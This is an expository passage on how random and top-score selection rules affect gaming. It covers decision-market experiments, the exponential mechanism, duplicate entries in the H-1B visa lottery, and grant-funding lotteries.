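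Each trader played eight rounds under one of four rules. The program drew from both urns, flipped a coin to pick one, picked the urn with the higher price, or used soft selection on the two prices. Traders cannot profit by lying when the program draws from both urns or flips a coin, so these two rules served as benchmarks.

Under the top-score rule, a trader can earn more by lying when the worse urn has the less accurate price. Suppose both markets open at 60%. An honest trader raises the good urn's price to 68% and lowers the bad urn's to 32%. The program then draws from the good urn, and under the logarithmic rule the trader expects to earn 0.014 for correcting that price by 8 points. If the trader instead lowers the good urn's price to 31%, the program draws from the bad urn, and the trader expects to earn 0.160 for correcting that urn's price by 28 points.

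The researchers made this opportunity easy to see. The trading screen showed the expected payoff in each market, and nearly half of the applicants failed a test on the rules and could not take part. On average, manipulating the market paid five times as much as trading honestly.

| How the program chose | Rounds in which the worse urn had the higher price | Rounds in which the program picked the worse urn |
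|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | – |
| Coin flip | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Soft selection | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Top-score rule | 21.8% | 21.8% |

These figures cover all rounds, including those in which traders could not gain by lying. In the rounds where they could, the errors in the two prices totaled about 34 points when the program drew from both urns. The total was 5.7 points higher under the top-score rule and 5.8 points higher under soft selection. Teschner and colleagues mark both increases as significant at the 1% level, but the standard errors of about 2.6 points imply p-values between 2% and 3%. In the other rounds, the rule made no significant difference.

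Most people probably did not lie. In the example above, a full lie moves the good urn's price by more than 36 points, so one liar in every six traders would be enough for an average increase of about 6 points. Teschner and colleagues also attribute the manipulation to a select group. They report that in trial runs even they felt tempted to trade honestly, because pushing a price towards what one believes is such a strong habit.

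Soft selection did not reduce the errors, but this may not be evidence against the theory. Under the theory, traders are sure to have an incentive to be honest only with inverse-probability payment, which the main text of the paper does not mention. If honest prices in the example led the program to pick the good urn two thirds of the time, a trader receiving ordinary payments would do best to price the good urn about 2 points too low and the bad one about 4 points too high.

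Those two lies add up to about 6 points, close to the increase the researchers measured. The match is probably a coincidence, since traders missed by about 17 points per market even when they had no reason to lie, which is too imprecise for lies of that size to be carefully calculated. More likely, some people noticed that the worse urn offered a bigger payoff and steered the program towards it, without working out how the soft rule changed the risk.

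### What the random choices cost

When one urn holds 68 black balls and the other 32, the error rates in the table imply a 60% chance of drawing a black ball under the top-score rule and 54% under soft selection. If prices had been as accurate as when the program drew from both urns, the chance under the top-score rule would have been 62%. Manipulation therefore lowered the chance by less than 2 percentage points under that rule. Under soft selection, the chance was about 8 points below 62%, because that rule did not remove the manipulation and also added random mistakes.

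This rule was very soft, since its error rate implies that it picked the higher-priced urn only about two thirds of the time. A sharper random rule would have made fewer mistakes, but the possible gain was small. Even if prices had become as accurate as in that benchmark, the rule would have had to pick the higher-priced urn at least 93% of the time to beat the top-score rule. Inverse-probability payments on the other urn would then have been at least 14 times the ordinary payments.

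These figures depend on how often people lied, and successful manipulation was worth only cents, since participants earned $2.49 on average for about 15 minutes. If most traders had told the full lie, the top-score rule would often have picked the worse urn, and the benefits of a random rule could have outweighed its drawbacks. Teschner and colleagues argue that company employees who trade in a prediction market are usually experts in their field, not in gaming markets. But they add that a large open market is more likely to attract someone with both kinds of expertise, and that manipulation depends on a few such people rather than the average trader.

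### Adding a second trader

Teschner and colleagues then put 186 other people into pairs, and both members of each pair traded in the same two markets under a time limit. Having a second trader makes the lie in the example risky. If one trader lowers the good urn's price to 31%, the other can push it back up to 68% and expect to earn 0.29. The program then picks the good urn, and the liar expects to lose 0.27 for making its price less accurate.

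This test compared the top-score rule only with a coin flip. In the rounds where traders could gain from lying, price errors were 0.6 points lower under the top-score rule, and the researchers concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. With 283 pairs of markets and a standard error of 5.0 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points lower to 9 points higher, which includes the 5.7-point increase that the same rule produced among lone traders.

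A second trader also can't protect against a lie told in the last second. Teschner and colleagues saw no sign that people learned this trick in eight rounds, but traders elsewhere have. The American Civics Exchange, a forecasting contest on political events, froze its prices once a month and awarded cash prizes based on them. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The operators then switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day. Doing the same in a decision market would make late lies riskier without making the selector choose a worse option on purpose.

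### Traders who each know a little

In most real markets, each adviser has only part of the relevant information, and the market has to combine what they know. *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics* (Forsell, 2016) compared prediction markets with decision markets under random and top-score rules. The decision markets were less accurate than the prediction markets, probably because they are more complicated, Forsell thinks. The choice of rule made little difference.

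*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) describes a task in which groups of six traded five contracts, each covering a different range in which a number might fall. Because this task was complicated, ElKashef designed a simpler test with 96 people at the University of Auckland.

The options were again two urns. Each was equally likely to be a red urn, with eight red balls and two blue, or a blue urn, with two red balls and eight blue. The selector wanted a red urn. Four people traded in the markets for both urns. Two had each seen one ball from the first urn, and the other two had each seen one ball from the second. An urn is 94% likely to be red if both balls seen from it are red, 50% likely if there is one of each color, and 6% likely if both are blue.

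ElKashef used three versions of the game, with 32 people and 128 markets in each. In the control version, the program revealed both urns and paid out on both, as in two ordinary prediction markets. Under the top-score rule, it revealed only the urn with the higher price. Under the random rule, it revealed that urn 75% of the time and the other urn 25% of the time. The random version used inverse-probability payment, so a correct contract paid $1.33 on the higher-priced urn and $4 on the other.

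On average, final prices missed the correct probability by 19.8 percentage points in the control version, 22.4 under the random rule and 25.2 under the top-score rule. The increase over the control was statistically significant for the top-score rule (5.4 points) but not for the random rule (2.6 points). The 2.8-point difference between the two rules was also not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favour of the top-score rule to 7 points in favour of the random rule.

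The difference was largest for urns that looked bad. The table gives the average price in per cent, with the average error in brackets.

| Balls that traders saw | Correct price | Both urns revealed | Random rule | Top-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue | 5.9 | 18.5 (13.1) | 28.7 (22.8) | 36.4 (31.0) |
| One of each | 50.0 | 50.1 (28.3) | 55.4 (23.0) | 63.4 (23.4) |
| Two red | 94.1 | 81.6 (13.2) | 73.6 (20.7) | 75.1 (20.9) |

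When both balls were blue, the random rule's error was 8.2 points smaller than the top-score rule's. The difference was significant, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one of three groups of markets, and it is not significant on ElKashef's other measure of error, which compares log odds. The tests also appear to treat every market as independent, although the same four people traded in both markets of each round and all the data for each rule came from only 32 people.

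The comparison between the rules may understate the benefit of the random one, because the people who traded under it were somewhat less accurate to begin with. All participants had first traded in pairs in a simple prediction market on a single urn. The average error there was 17.2 points for the random-rule group, 13.6 for the top-score group and 13.8 for the control group. From that market to the main test, the average error rose by 5.2 points under the random rule, 6.0 in the control version and 11.6 under the top-score rule.

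The rise in the control group also supports Forsell's explanation. Nobody in that group had a reason to lie, yet trading on two urns with four people added 6 points to the error. The top-score rule added about another 6 points.

### Lying or neglect?

The errors under ElKashef's top-score rule may have come more from traders neglecting one urn than from traders trying to deceive. A contract on the rejected urn paid nothing, and money left over at the end of a round was worthless, so traders had good reason to spend everything on the urn they expected the program to reveal. Under the top-score rule, about four fifths of a group's contracts were on the more heavily traded urn, compared with less than three fifths in the other two versions. Prices opened at 50%, so the price of a bad urn stayed much too high if few people traded it down.

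Traders under the top-score rule also held fewer contracts that paid out if an urn was blue. ElKashef suggests they avoided these contracts because buying them lowers the urn's price, which makes the program less likely to reveal the urn and pay out. This behaviour fits Chen and colleagues' comparison with an exam, in which students neglect the questions they expect nobody to grade. The random rule gave the less promising urn a one-in-four chance of being revealed and a fourfold payment if it was, and traders then spread their money about as evenly as in the control version.

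Neglect harms the selector only if it changes the decision. Under both rules, urns with better signals still had higher average prices, but the gaps were smaller than in the control version. An urn with two red balls was priced on average 31.5 points above an urn with one ball of each color in the control version, 18.2 points above it under the random rule, and 11.7 under the top-score rule. A smaller gap makes ordinary trading errors more likely to put the wrong urn ahead, though ElKashef does not report how often this happened.

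The loss from the random draw is easier to estimate. If prices were always correct, the top-score rule would find a red urn 70% of the time in this game, and the 75/25 draw 60% of the time. Better prices under the draw could make up for this loss only if pricing errors led the top-score rule to the worse urn in about a quarter of cases, giving more weight to cases where the urns differed more. Choosing the favourite 95% of the time would reduce the success rate by only 2 percentage points, but a correct contract on the other urn would then pay $20.

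### Agents that learn by trial and error

People who trade for eight rounds may not have time to discover the best lie. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated software agents that could practise for many thousands of rounds in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. Each agent saw a ball from one of two urns, received the previous forecast and reported a new one. Its payment depended on how much it improved the forecast for the chosen urn. The agent then slightly adjusted the weights in its forecasting formula in the direction that would have earned it more.

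Under the random rule, the selector took the more promising urn 90% of the time and used inverse-probability payment. The agents learned to report honestly, and groups of 3 to 15 agents became as accurate as a single agent that saw all the balls. The selector found fewer red urns than it could have because it deliberately took the less promising urn one time in ten.

Under the top-score rule, most agents that reported alone also learned to be honest, even though they could have earned more by lying. Others learned to lie selectively, depending on their starting weights. If they saw a red ball from one urn, they reported that urn's chances accurately and understated the other's. This steered the selector towards the urn they knew something about, where they could earn more.

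No agent learned the matching lie after seeing a blue ball, although it would also have raised the agent's score. A blue ball makes its urn look worse, so getting the selector to choose that urn requires a much bigger lie about the other one. A lie too small to change the decision only lowers the score, so an agent that learns through small adjustments never reaches one big enough to raise it. Human traders who experiment cautiously might miss the large lie for the same reason, but someone who works out the incentives in advance would not. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a more global search method might find such strategies.

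When three agents reported in turn under the top-score rule, the first learned to overstate each urn's chance of being red. Its forecast for an urn counts only if that urn is still ahead after the other agents have reported, and urns that stay ahead are red more often than the first agent's own ball suggests. A higher forecast is therefore more accurate in the cases that count. Inverse-probability payment removes this effect.

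Under the top-score rule, the later agents learned to correct the first one's exaggeration, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. The main difference was that the first agent earned far more than the others under the top-score rule, while all three earned similar amounts under the random rule. In this simulation, the selector could have used the top-score rule without getting worse forecasts, as long as it used only the last one.

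The same reasoning may explain some of the overpricing in ElKashef's markets. A person who had seen a blue ball could expect the program to reveal that urn mainly when the other person's ball was red. So a price above what a single blue ball implied could be a sensible forecast for the cases that would pay out.

### Traders with a stake in the decision

Traders in these experiments cared which option the selector took only because it affected their trading profits. Many real advisers care about the choice itself, and experiments on whether they can distort prices have had mixed results. According to Teschner and colleagues' summary of earlier work, an experiment by Robin Hanson and colleagues found that manipulators could not make prices less accurate, and Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that markets are very hard to manipulate when they have many traders with limited money. But *Affecting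 Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) showed that manipulation can succeed and mislead people who rely on the prices. Gimpel and Teschner also found manipulation in decision markets when traders had an outside interest in the result.

One possible defence is for the selector to look at the individual trades as well as the final price. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi argue that a selector who can see these trades can identify manipulation fairly easily. This defence can be used with the top-score rule, but the selector must judge which trades to discount, and traders may dispute that decision.

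Manipulators can also do damage without moving prices much, by making the selector trust the market less. In one experiment, participants acted as managers and chose policies with the help of a prediction market. They relied too little on prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. A manager who gives prices less weight is in effect using a softer rule, but it lacks the benefits of a planned random draw because traders do not know the odds in advance and the manager cannot scale their payments to those odds.

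### A decision market for choosing replications

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a decision market to choose which published studies to repeat (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 2024). In the market, 162 social scientists traded on whether the results of 41 online experiments would hold up. They knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the rest.

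Under this rule, every study could be selected. The studies with the highest and lowest prices were certain to be tested, and each of the 17 in the middle had about a 12% chance. A trader who pushed down the price of a promising study could not count on the researchers dropping it, because a very low price would also get it selected. The results held up for 83% of the highest-priced studies and 33% of the lowest-priced ones, so the prices helped predict which results would hold up.

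The experiment did not include a version without the random draws, so it cannot show whether they made the forecasts more honest.

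## How much protection can a random rule guarantee, and how can it be gamed in turn?

A soft rule limits how much a proposer can gain by inflating the score of one entry, but a proposer who can submit many entries gets around this limit.

### The limit for one entry

Under soft selection, inflating a score by Δ points multiplies the candidate's weight, exp(λ × score), by exp(λΔ). The total weight grows too, so a chance of p becomes

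p × exp(λΔ) / (1 − p + p × exp(λΔ)),

which is never more than exp(λΔ) times p. With λΔ = 0.1, the limit is 1.105 times, and a candidate with a 25% chance gets to 26.9%.

The selector needs to know how large Δ can be, which usually means capping the scores, but not how the proposer inflated the score or how the rivals scored. In percentage points, the gain is largest for a candidate whose chance of selection rises from below one half to equally far above it. That gain is at most 2.5 points when λΔ is 0.1, 24 points when λΔ is 1, and 76 points when λΔ is 4.

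### The exponential mechanism

In 2007, the computer scientists Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar turned this limit into a general method for group decisions, called the exponential mechanism. It grew out of differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data under which changing one person's data barely changes the odds of any result. Someone who can barely change the odds has little to gain from lying, a point that *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) credits to McSherry and Talwar.

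Suppose 1,000 employees each rate ten possible sites for a new office from 0 to 1, and the company applies soft selection to the total ratings. By changing all ten ratings, one employee can raise some totals and lower others by up to 1 each, which changes each site's chance by a factor of at most exp(2λ). At λ = 0.05, that factor is 1.105. If the employee values each site between 0 and 1, lying can raise the outcome's expected value to them by at most 10.5%.

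The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) call a rule approximately truthful if, for some small number ε, no participant can gain more than ε on average by misreporting, whatever the others report.

In exchange for this protection, the company sometimes picks a worse site. With ten sites, the average loss is greatest when one site is well ahead and the other nine are tied. At λ = 0.05, the worst case is a lead of 42 points, where the company loses 22 points of total rating on average. Spread over 1,000 employees, that is 0.022 each. With 100 employees, the loss could still reach 22 points, or 0.22 each, which is ten times as much for the same protection.

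The method sacrifices much more quality in a contest, where each proposer controls a whole score. Suppose there are ten candidates and the scorer has a flaw that can add one point to a candidate's score. Setting λ to 0.1 ensures that exploiting the flaw multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by no more than 1.105. But if one candidate is truly 21 points better than nine equal rivals, it wins only 48% of the time, and the selector loses 11 points of quality on average. The top-score rule would pick the best candidate every time, because a one-point exploit can't close a 21-point gap.

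### When honesty hardly matters

A weakness of approximate truthfulness is that if no single report changes the odds much, an employee loses almost nothing by lying or rating carelessly. Many such reports together could still make the totals misleading.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) combines two rules to remove the small incentive to lie that the exponential mechanism can leave. The selector usually applies the exponential mechanism, but occasionally switches to a rule that leaves anyone who lies worse off. If a lie gains at most 0.01 under the exponential mechanism and loses at least 0.2 under the other rule, using the other rule 5% of the time makes honesty the better choice. In the settings that Nissim and colleagues study, the result falls short of the best possible one by an amount on the order of one over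 the square root of the number of participants, or roughly 0.1 for 100 people and 0.01 for 10,000. Their method involves no payments, whereas *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* uses payments to make honesty exactly optimal.

All these guarantees weaken when one person controls several reports. At λ = 0.05, an employee with ten accounts can change a site's chance by a factor of up to exp(20λ), or 2.7, instead of 1.105 with one account.

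### Entering more than once

In a contest, an entrant can get around the limit even more simply by submitting extra entries, without inflating any score. Suppose ten entrants have equal scores, so that each has a 10% chance. If one of them submits ten copies of its entry, it owns ten of the 19 entries in the pool, and its chance rises to 53% at any value of λ.

Copies can also help a weak entry win. The table uses the same four candidates, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and shows the chance that the proposer of the weakest one wins.

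| Rule | One entry | Ten copies | A hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery (λ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Soft selection, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Soft selection, λ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Soft selection, λ = 4 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Draw from the top half | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Top-score rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Submitting k copies has the same effect as raising one entry's score by log(k)/λ. Ten copies are worth 2.3 points at λ = 1, but 23 points at λ = 0.1. A selector who lowers λ to discourage score inflation therefore makes copying more rewarding relative to inflating a score.

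The draw from the top half fails for a different reason. Padding the pool with weak entries lowers the score needed to qualify. Ten copies of the weakest entry expand the pool to 13, so six entries now qualify (rounding down). Three of those are the better candidates and three are copies.

Under the top-score rule, copying a losing entry gains nothing if every copy gets the same score. But if the scorer is noisy and scores each copy separately, each copy is another chance at a lucky score. With ten entrants of equal quality, one who submits ten copies while the others submit one entry each again wins 53% of the time.

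### Limiting the number of entries

The most direct remedy is to allow only one entry per person. The selector then needs a reliable way to identify people, and a proposer may still recruit friends to enter on its behalf.

A selector can merge duplicates without checking identities by giving a group of identical entries the combined weight of one entry. But a proposer can reword each copy, and a selector who also merges similar entries will merge honest entries from people who had the same idea.

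A quality threshold before the draw keeps out copies of weak entries if the threshold is a fixed standard rather than a fraction of the pool. It doesn't keep out copies of an entry that passes. If ten equal entrants all pass, and one submits ten copies while the others submit one each, that entrant still has a 53% chance of winning.

An entry fee makes each copy more expensive, but it may not reduce total spending on copies. Buying tickets in a plain lottery is a Tullock contest with r = 1, where the number of tickets is the output. With ten equal rivals, a prize worth $10,000 and a fee of $10, each rival buys about 90 tickets in equilibrium. Each still has a 10% chance of winning, and together they spend $9,000. A fee of $215 cuts the number of tickets to about four each, but total spending stays close to $9,000. The fee would have to exceed $818 to stop rivals from buying a second ticket.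 At that price, ten single tickets would still cost about $8,180 in total, although the selector would receive the money.

### The H-1B visa draw

The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, provides unusually clear evidence on copying. An annual cap limits new visas, and when demand exceeds it, the immigration agency, USCIS, selects at random. Employers used to file a complete petition for each worker before the draw. USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* explains that these petitions were often long and that a short electronic registration replaced them at this stage. The registration cost $10.

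Several employers could register the same worker, and each registration was a separate entry in the draw. The number of extra entries grew quickly, according to the agency's figures, reproduced in WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. The draw for each fiscal year takes place in the spring before that year starts.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Registrations for workers with more than one | Share of all eligible registrations |
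|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the 2024 draw, about 96,000 workers had more than one registration, averaging 4.3 each. USCIS picked about 25% of registrations over all rounds of selection. A worker with one registration therefore had about a 25% chance of being selected, while a worker with four had about a 68% chance of being selected at least once.

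Some of these workers probably had several real job offers, so the count alone doesn't prove gaming. But *FY 2024 H-1B Data Underscores Need for Modernization of U.S. Immigration System*, from the human resources association SHRM, reports serious concerns that employers had worked together to submit multiple registrations for the same person.

For the 2025 draw, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, changed the lottery to select workers instead of registrations. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) identifies workers by passport or travel document and gives each the same chance, however many employers register them.

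Registrations for workers registered more than once fell by 88% in one year. *USCIS Updates Fiscal Year 2025 H-1B Cap Registration Process* shows that the number of workers hardly changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000, and the number of employers rose slightly, from about 52,000 to 52,700. The average number of registrations per worker dropped from 1.70 to 1.06. If most of the extra registrations had reflected real competing job offers, employers would have had little reason to stop submitting them.

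The change also helped workers with a single registration. In the first round for 2024, USCIS selected 110,791 registrations, which gave each one about a 15% chance. In the first round for 2025, it selected 114,017 workers, about 26% of those registered (USCIS, 2024). The gap narrowed in later rounds, when the agency filled places left empty by the first. After all rounds, a worker with one registration had about a 25% chance in 2024 and a 29% chance in 2025.

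This evidence comes from one before-and-after comparison, and fear of fraud investigations may have contributed to the fall. The fee was still $10 for the 2025 draw, so it did not contribute.

The further fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) gives an average of 1.01 registrations per worker, so duplicates had almost disappeared. But the number of workers with a single registration also dropped, from 423,028 to 336,153, which accounts for more than two thirds of the decline. The fee had risen to $215 by then, and Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* suggests that this led employers to register only the candidates they were committed to hiring.

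### Weighting the draw by wage

With duplicates under control, DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gave employers a different reason to alter their registrations by making the odds depend on pay, starting with the 2027 draw. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds*, a registration gets one entry in the draw for a job at wage level I, two for level II, three for level III and four for level IV, though it can win only once.

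Each level adds one entry, so the proportional gain is largest at the bottom. Moving a job from level I to level II doubles its entries, while moving it from level III to level IV adds a third. If a single entry had a 15% chance, the chances at the four levels would be about 15%, 28%, 39% and 48%.

An employer can reach a higher wage level by raising the salary, which the government wants, or by misdescribing the job. Wage levels depend on occupation and location, so a salary that counts as level I for one job title in an expensive city might count as level II for another title or in a cheaper area. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026* describes several safeguards. The occupation code must match the real duties, and the wage level must be the same in the registration and the later petition. An employer listing several worksites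 must use the lowest wage level among them. USCIS can also deny or revoke a petition if the employer appears to have arranged the details to improve the odds of selection.

The first results do not show whether employers inflated wage levels. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* reports that registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600, and that 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level. The share of selected workers with advanced US degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%. USCIS had not yet released complete data.

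The weights would shift the results towards higher wages even if no employer changed anything. For example, if a quarter of registrations were at each level and the draw selected only a small fraction, level I would make up 10% of those selected. Employers may also have stopped registering people for low-paid jobs, or raised the pay for those jobs. A share of 17.7% is compatible with any mixture of these effects and with some misreporting.

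The fall in registrations may be partly due to another policy change, a $100,000 fee that the government imposed in September 2025 on employers bringing new H-1B workers from overseas. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) reports that litigation has temporarily blocked the fee. It also describes a proposal to raise the entry-level wage requirement from about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th. If the proposal takes effect, the same salary may count as a lower wage level, which will make comparisons across years even harder.

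A better test would compare the same employers and occupations before and after the change. An unusual number of salaries just above a level's threshold would show that employers were responding to the odds, although some might be paying more without gaming the rule. A shift towards job codes with low wage thresholds, without any change in the work, would be stronger evidence of gaming.

### How a grant lottery might save effort

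Researchers competing for grants spend time polishing proposals, which may improve their scores without making the proposed research much better. A draw among proposals that pass a quality check, like the British Academy's, might reduce this effort. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use such a draw, in 2013.

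In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) use a mathematical model to compare such a draw with an ordinary competition. Each researcher has an idea of a certain scientific value and decides how much work to put into a proposal. Strong proposals are easier to write for good ideas, so the scores help to identify those ideas. Writing takes time away from research, but it partly makes up for this by sharpening the researchers' ideas.

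In the main example, ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, most have a low value, and researchers recover a third of the cost of writing a proposal. If reviewers could rank proposals perfectly, the model's formulas would give the results below. In both cases the funder pays for 15% of the projects. Prestige here means a private benefit of 0.25 to a researcher who wins a grant, such as a better chance of promotion.

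| Per funded project | Top 15% win | Draw among the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientific value | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to proposal writing | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain to science | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net gain if winning also brings prestige | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The draw funds less valuable projects on average, but it saves enough time to produce a larger net gain. Researchers write less ambitious proposals because the qualifying standard is lower and meeting it gives them only a one-in-three chance of a grant. When winning also brings prestige, the ordinary competition takes more from science than it contributes.

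Gross and Bergstrom prove that in a lottery, the net gain per funded project depends only on the share of proposals that qualify for the draw, not on the share the funder can afford. A budget cut therefore leaves the lottery's efficiency unchanged, while it makes an ordinary competition more wasteful. They also consider a tiered lottery, in which better proposals have better odds. In their example, with odds in the ratio 3:2:1, both the value of the funded projects and the waste fall between those of the ordinary competition and the simple lottery.

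These numbers come from illustrative parameter values, not from data. In practice, reviewers also make mistakes, which already discourages the best applicants from overpolishing. More importantly for gaming, the model keeps the set of ideas the same under every rule and has each researcher enter only one, so it excludes the possibility that researchers would submit several if proposals took less work and the threshold were lower.

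Gross and Bergstrom found no data comparing the efficiency of grant competitions and partial lotteries, but they mention two cases in which funders tried to reduce applicants' work without changing the odds. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two one-stage competitions a year with a single two-stage one, but applicants' total workload did not fall meaningfully. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications, but researchers spent more time on them. Both cases fit the model's prediction that effort depends on the value of winning and the number of awards, regardless of the proposal's format.

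### What a lottery cannot fix

Random funding may also fail to improve the quality of research if other rewards still depend on a score. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Each laboratory has its own false positive rate, the chance that it finds support for a false hypothesis, which starts at 5%. In the basic version, journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, so about 36% of the first published findings are false.

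Older laboratories gradually close, and new ones copy the methods of a successful laboratory. The program chooses which one to copy by drawing ten at random and taking the one with the most publications. Careless methods produce more positive results and thus more publications, so they spread even though no laboratory sets out to cheat.

Smaldino and colleagues compared three ways of awarding grants. Funding the laboratories with the most publications sharply increased the share of false findings. Funding laboratories at random slowed the increase, but the eventual result was no better. The lottery removed the pressure to publish from the funding decision, but the choice of which laboratory to copy still rewarded publishing. Funding the laboratories with the lowest false positive rates kept the share of false findings low, especially when grants were small.

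A lottery worked much better with a quality threshold. Excluding only laboratories with a false positive rate of at least 30% often made the share of false findings 60% lower than under a pure lottery. Giving about 20% of grants to the most rigorous laboratories and the rest at random was also effective. Both approaches worked less well when grants were large, because a laboratory that won one early could publish a great deal before it needed another.

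The simulation by Smaldino and colleagues supports combining a lottery with an accurate threshold, but its funder knows every laboratory's true false positive rate. A real funder would have to estimate that rate, and laboratories could game the threshold by learning to appear rigorous. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that rigour is hard to judge and that people could game an automated assessment.

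### Entries in a real grant lottery

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports data from Freiraum, a German programme that funds new ideas for university teaching. Applicants first submit a statement of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation draws about 500 of these at random, and only the applicants drawn write a full proposal for review. The quality of the statement has no effect on the draw, so applicants have little reason to polish it but a strong reason to submit more than one.

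The foundation received 4,918 statements in 2023, the first year of the lottery, and 6,033 in 2024. Luebber and colleagues take this 23% increase as a sign that the lottery did not deter people. It could also mean that people had learned how little effort it took to enter. The year before the lottery offers no useful comparison, because the foundation then accepted proposals in order of arrival and closed the portal after 600.

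Before the draw, the foundation excluded identical or very similar statements from the same working group. In 2024, its eligibility check removed 241 statements, or 4% of the total. This suggests that obvious copying was uncommon, though the check may have missed carefully reworded statements. Applicants also knew that winners would have to write a full proposal, which makes a careless extra entry less attractive than an extra ticket in an ordinary lottery.

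The foundation invited 500 of the remaining 5,792 applicants to continue, and 461 submitted full proposals. It funded 152 of these, so an eligible applicant had a 2.6% chance of a grant.

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.1 million that a conventional competition would have cost. The higher figure comes from a simulation based on a survey that asked applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the lottery. Only about 16% of applicants started the survey.

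A lottery that attracts many more entries could lose part of the time it saves, because even short entries take time to write. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending an average of 10.7 hours on a statement and 72 hours on a full proposal. If those averages hold for everyone, the 6,033 statements took about 65,000 hours, roughly twice the time spent on the 461 full proposals.

Reviewers said that the full proposals were about as good as they had expected, but the researchers were not allowed to read them and so could not measure their quality. Applicants were almost evenly split between the lottery (49.6%) and a conventional competition (47.8%). They preferred the lottery for its lower workload, and the conventional process for its fairness and the expected quality of the winning projects.
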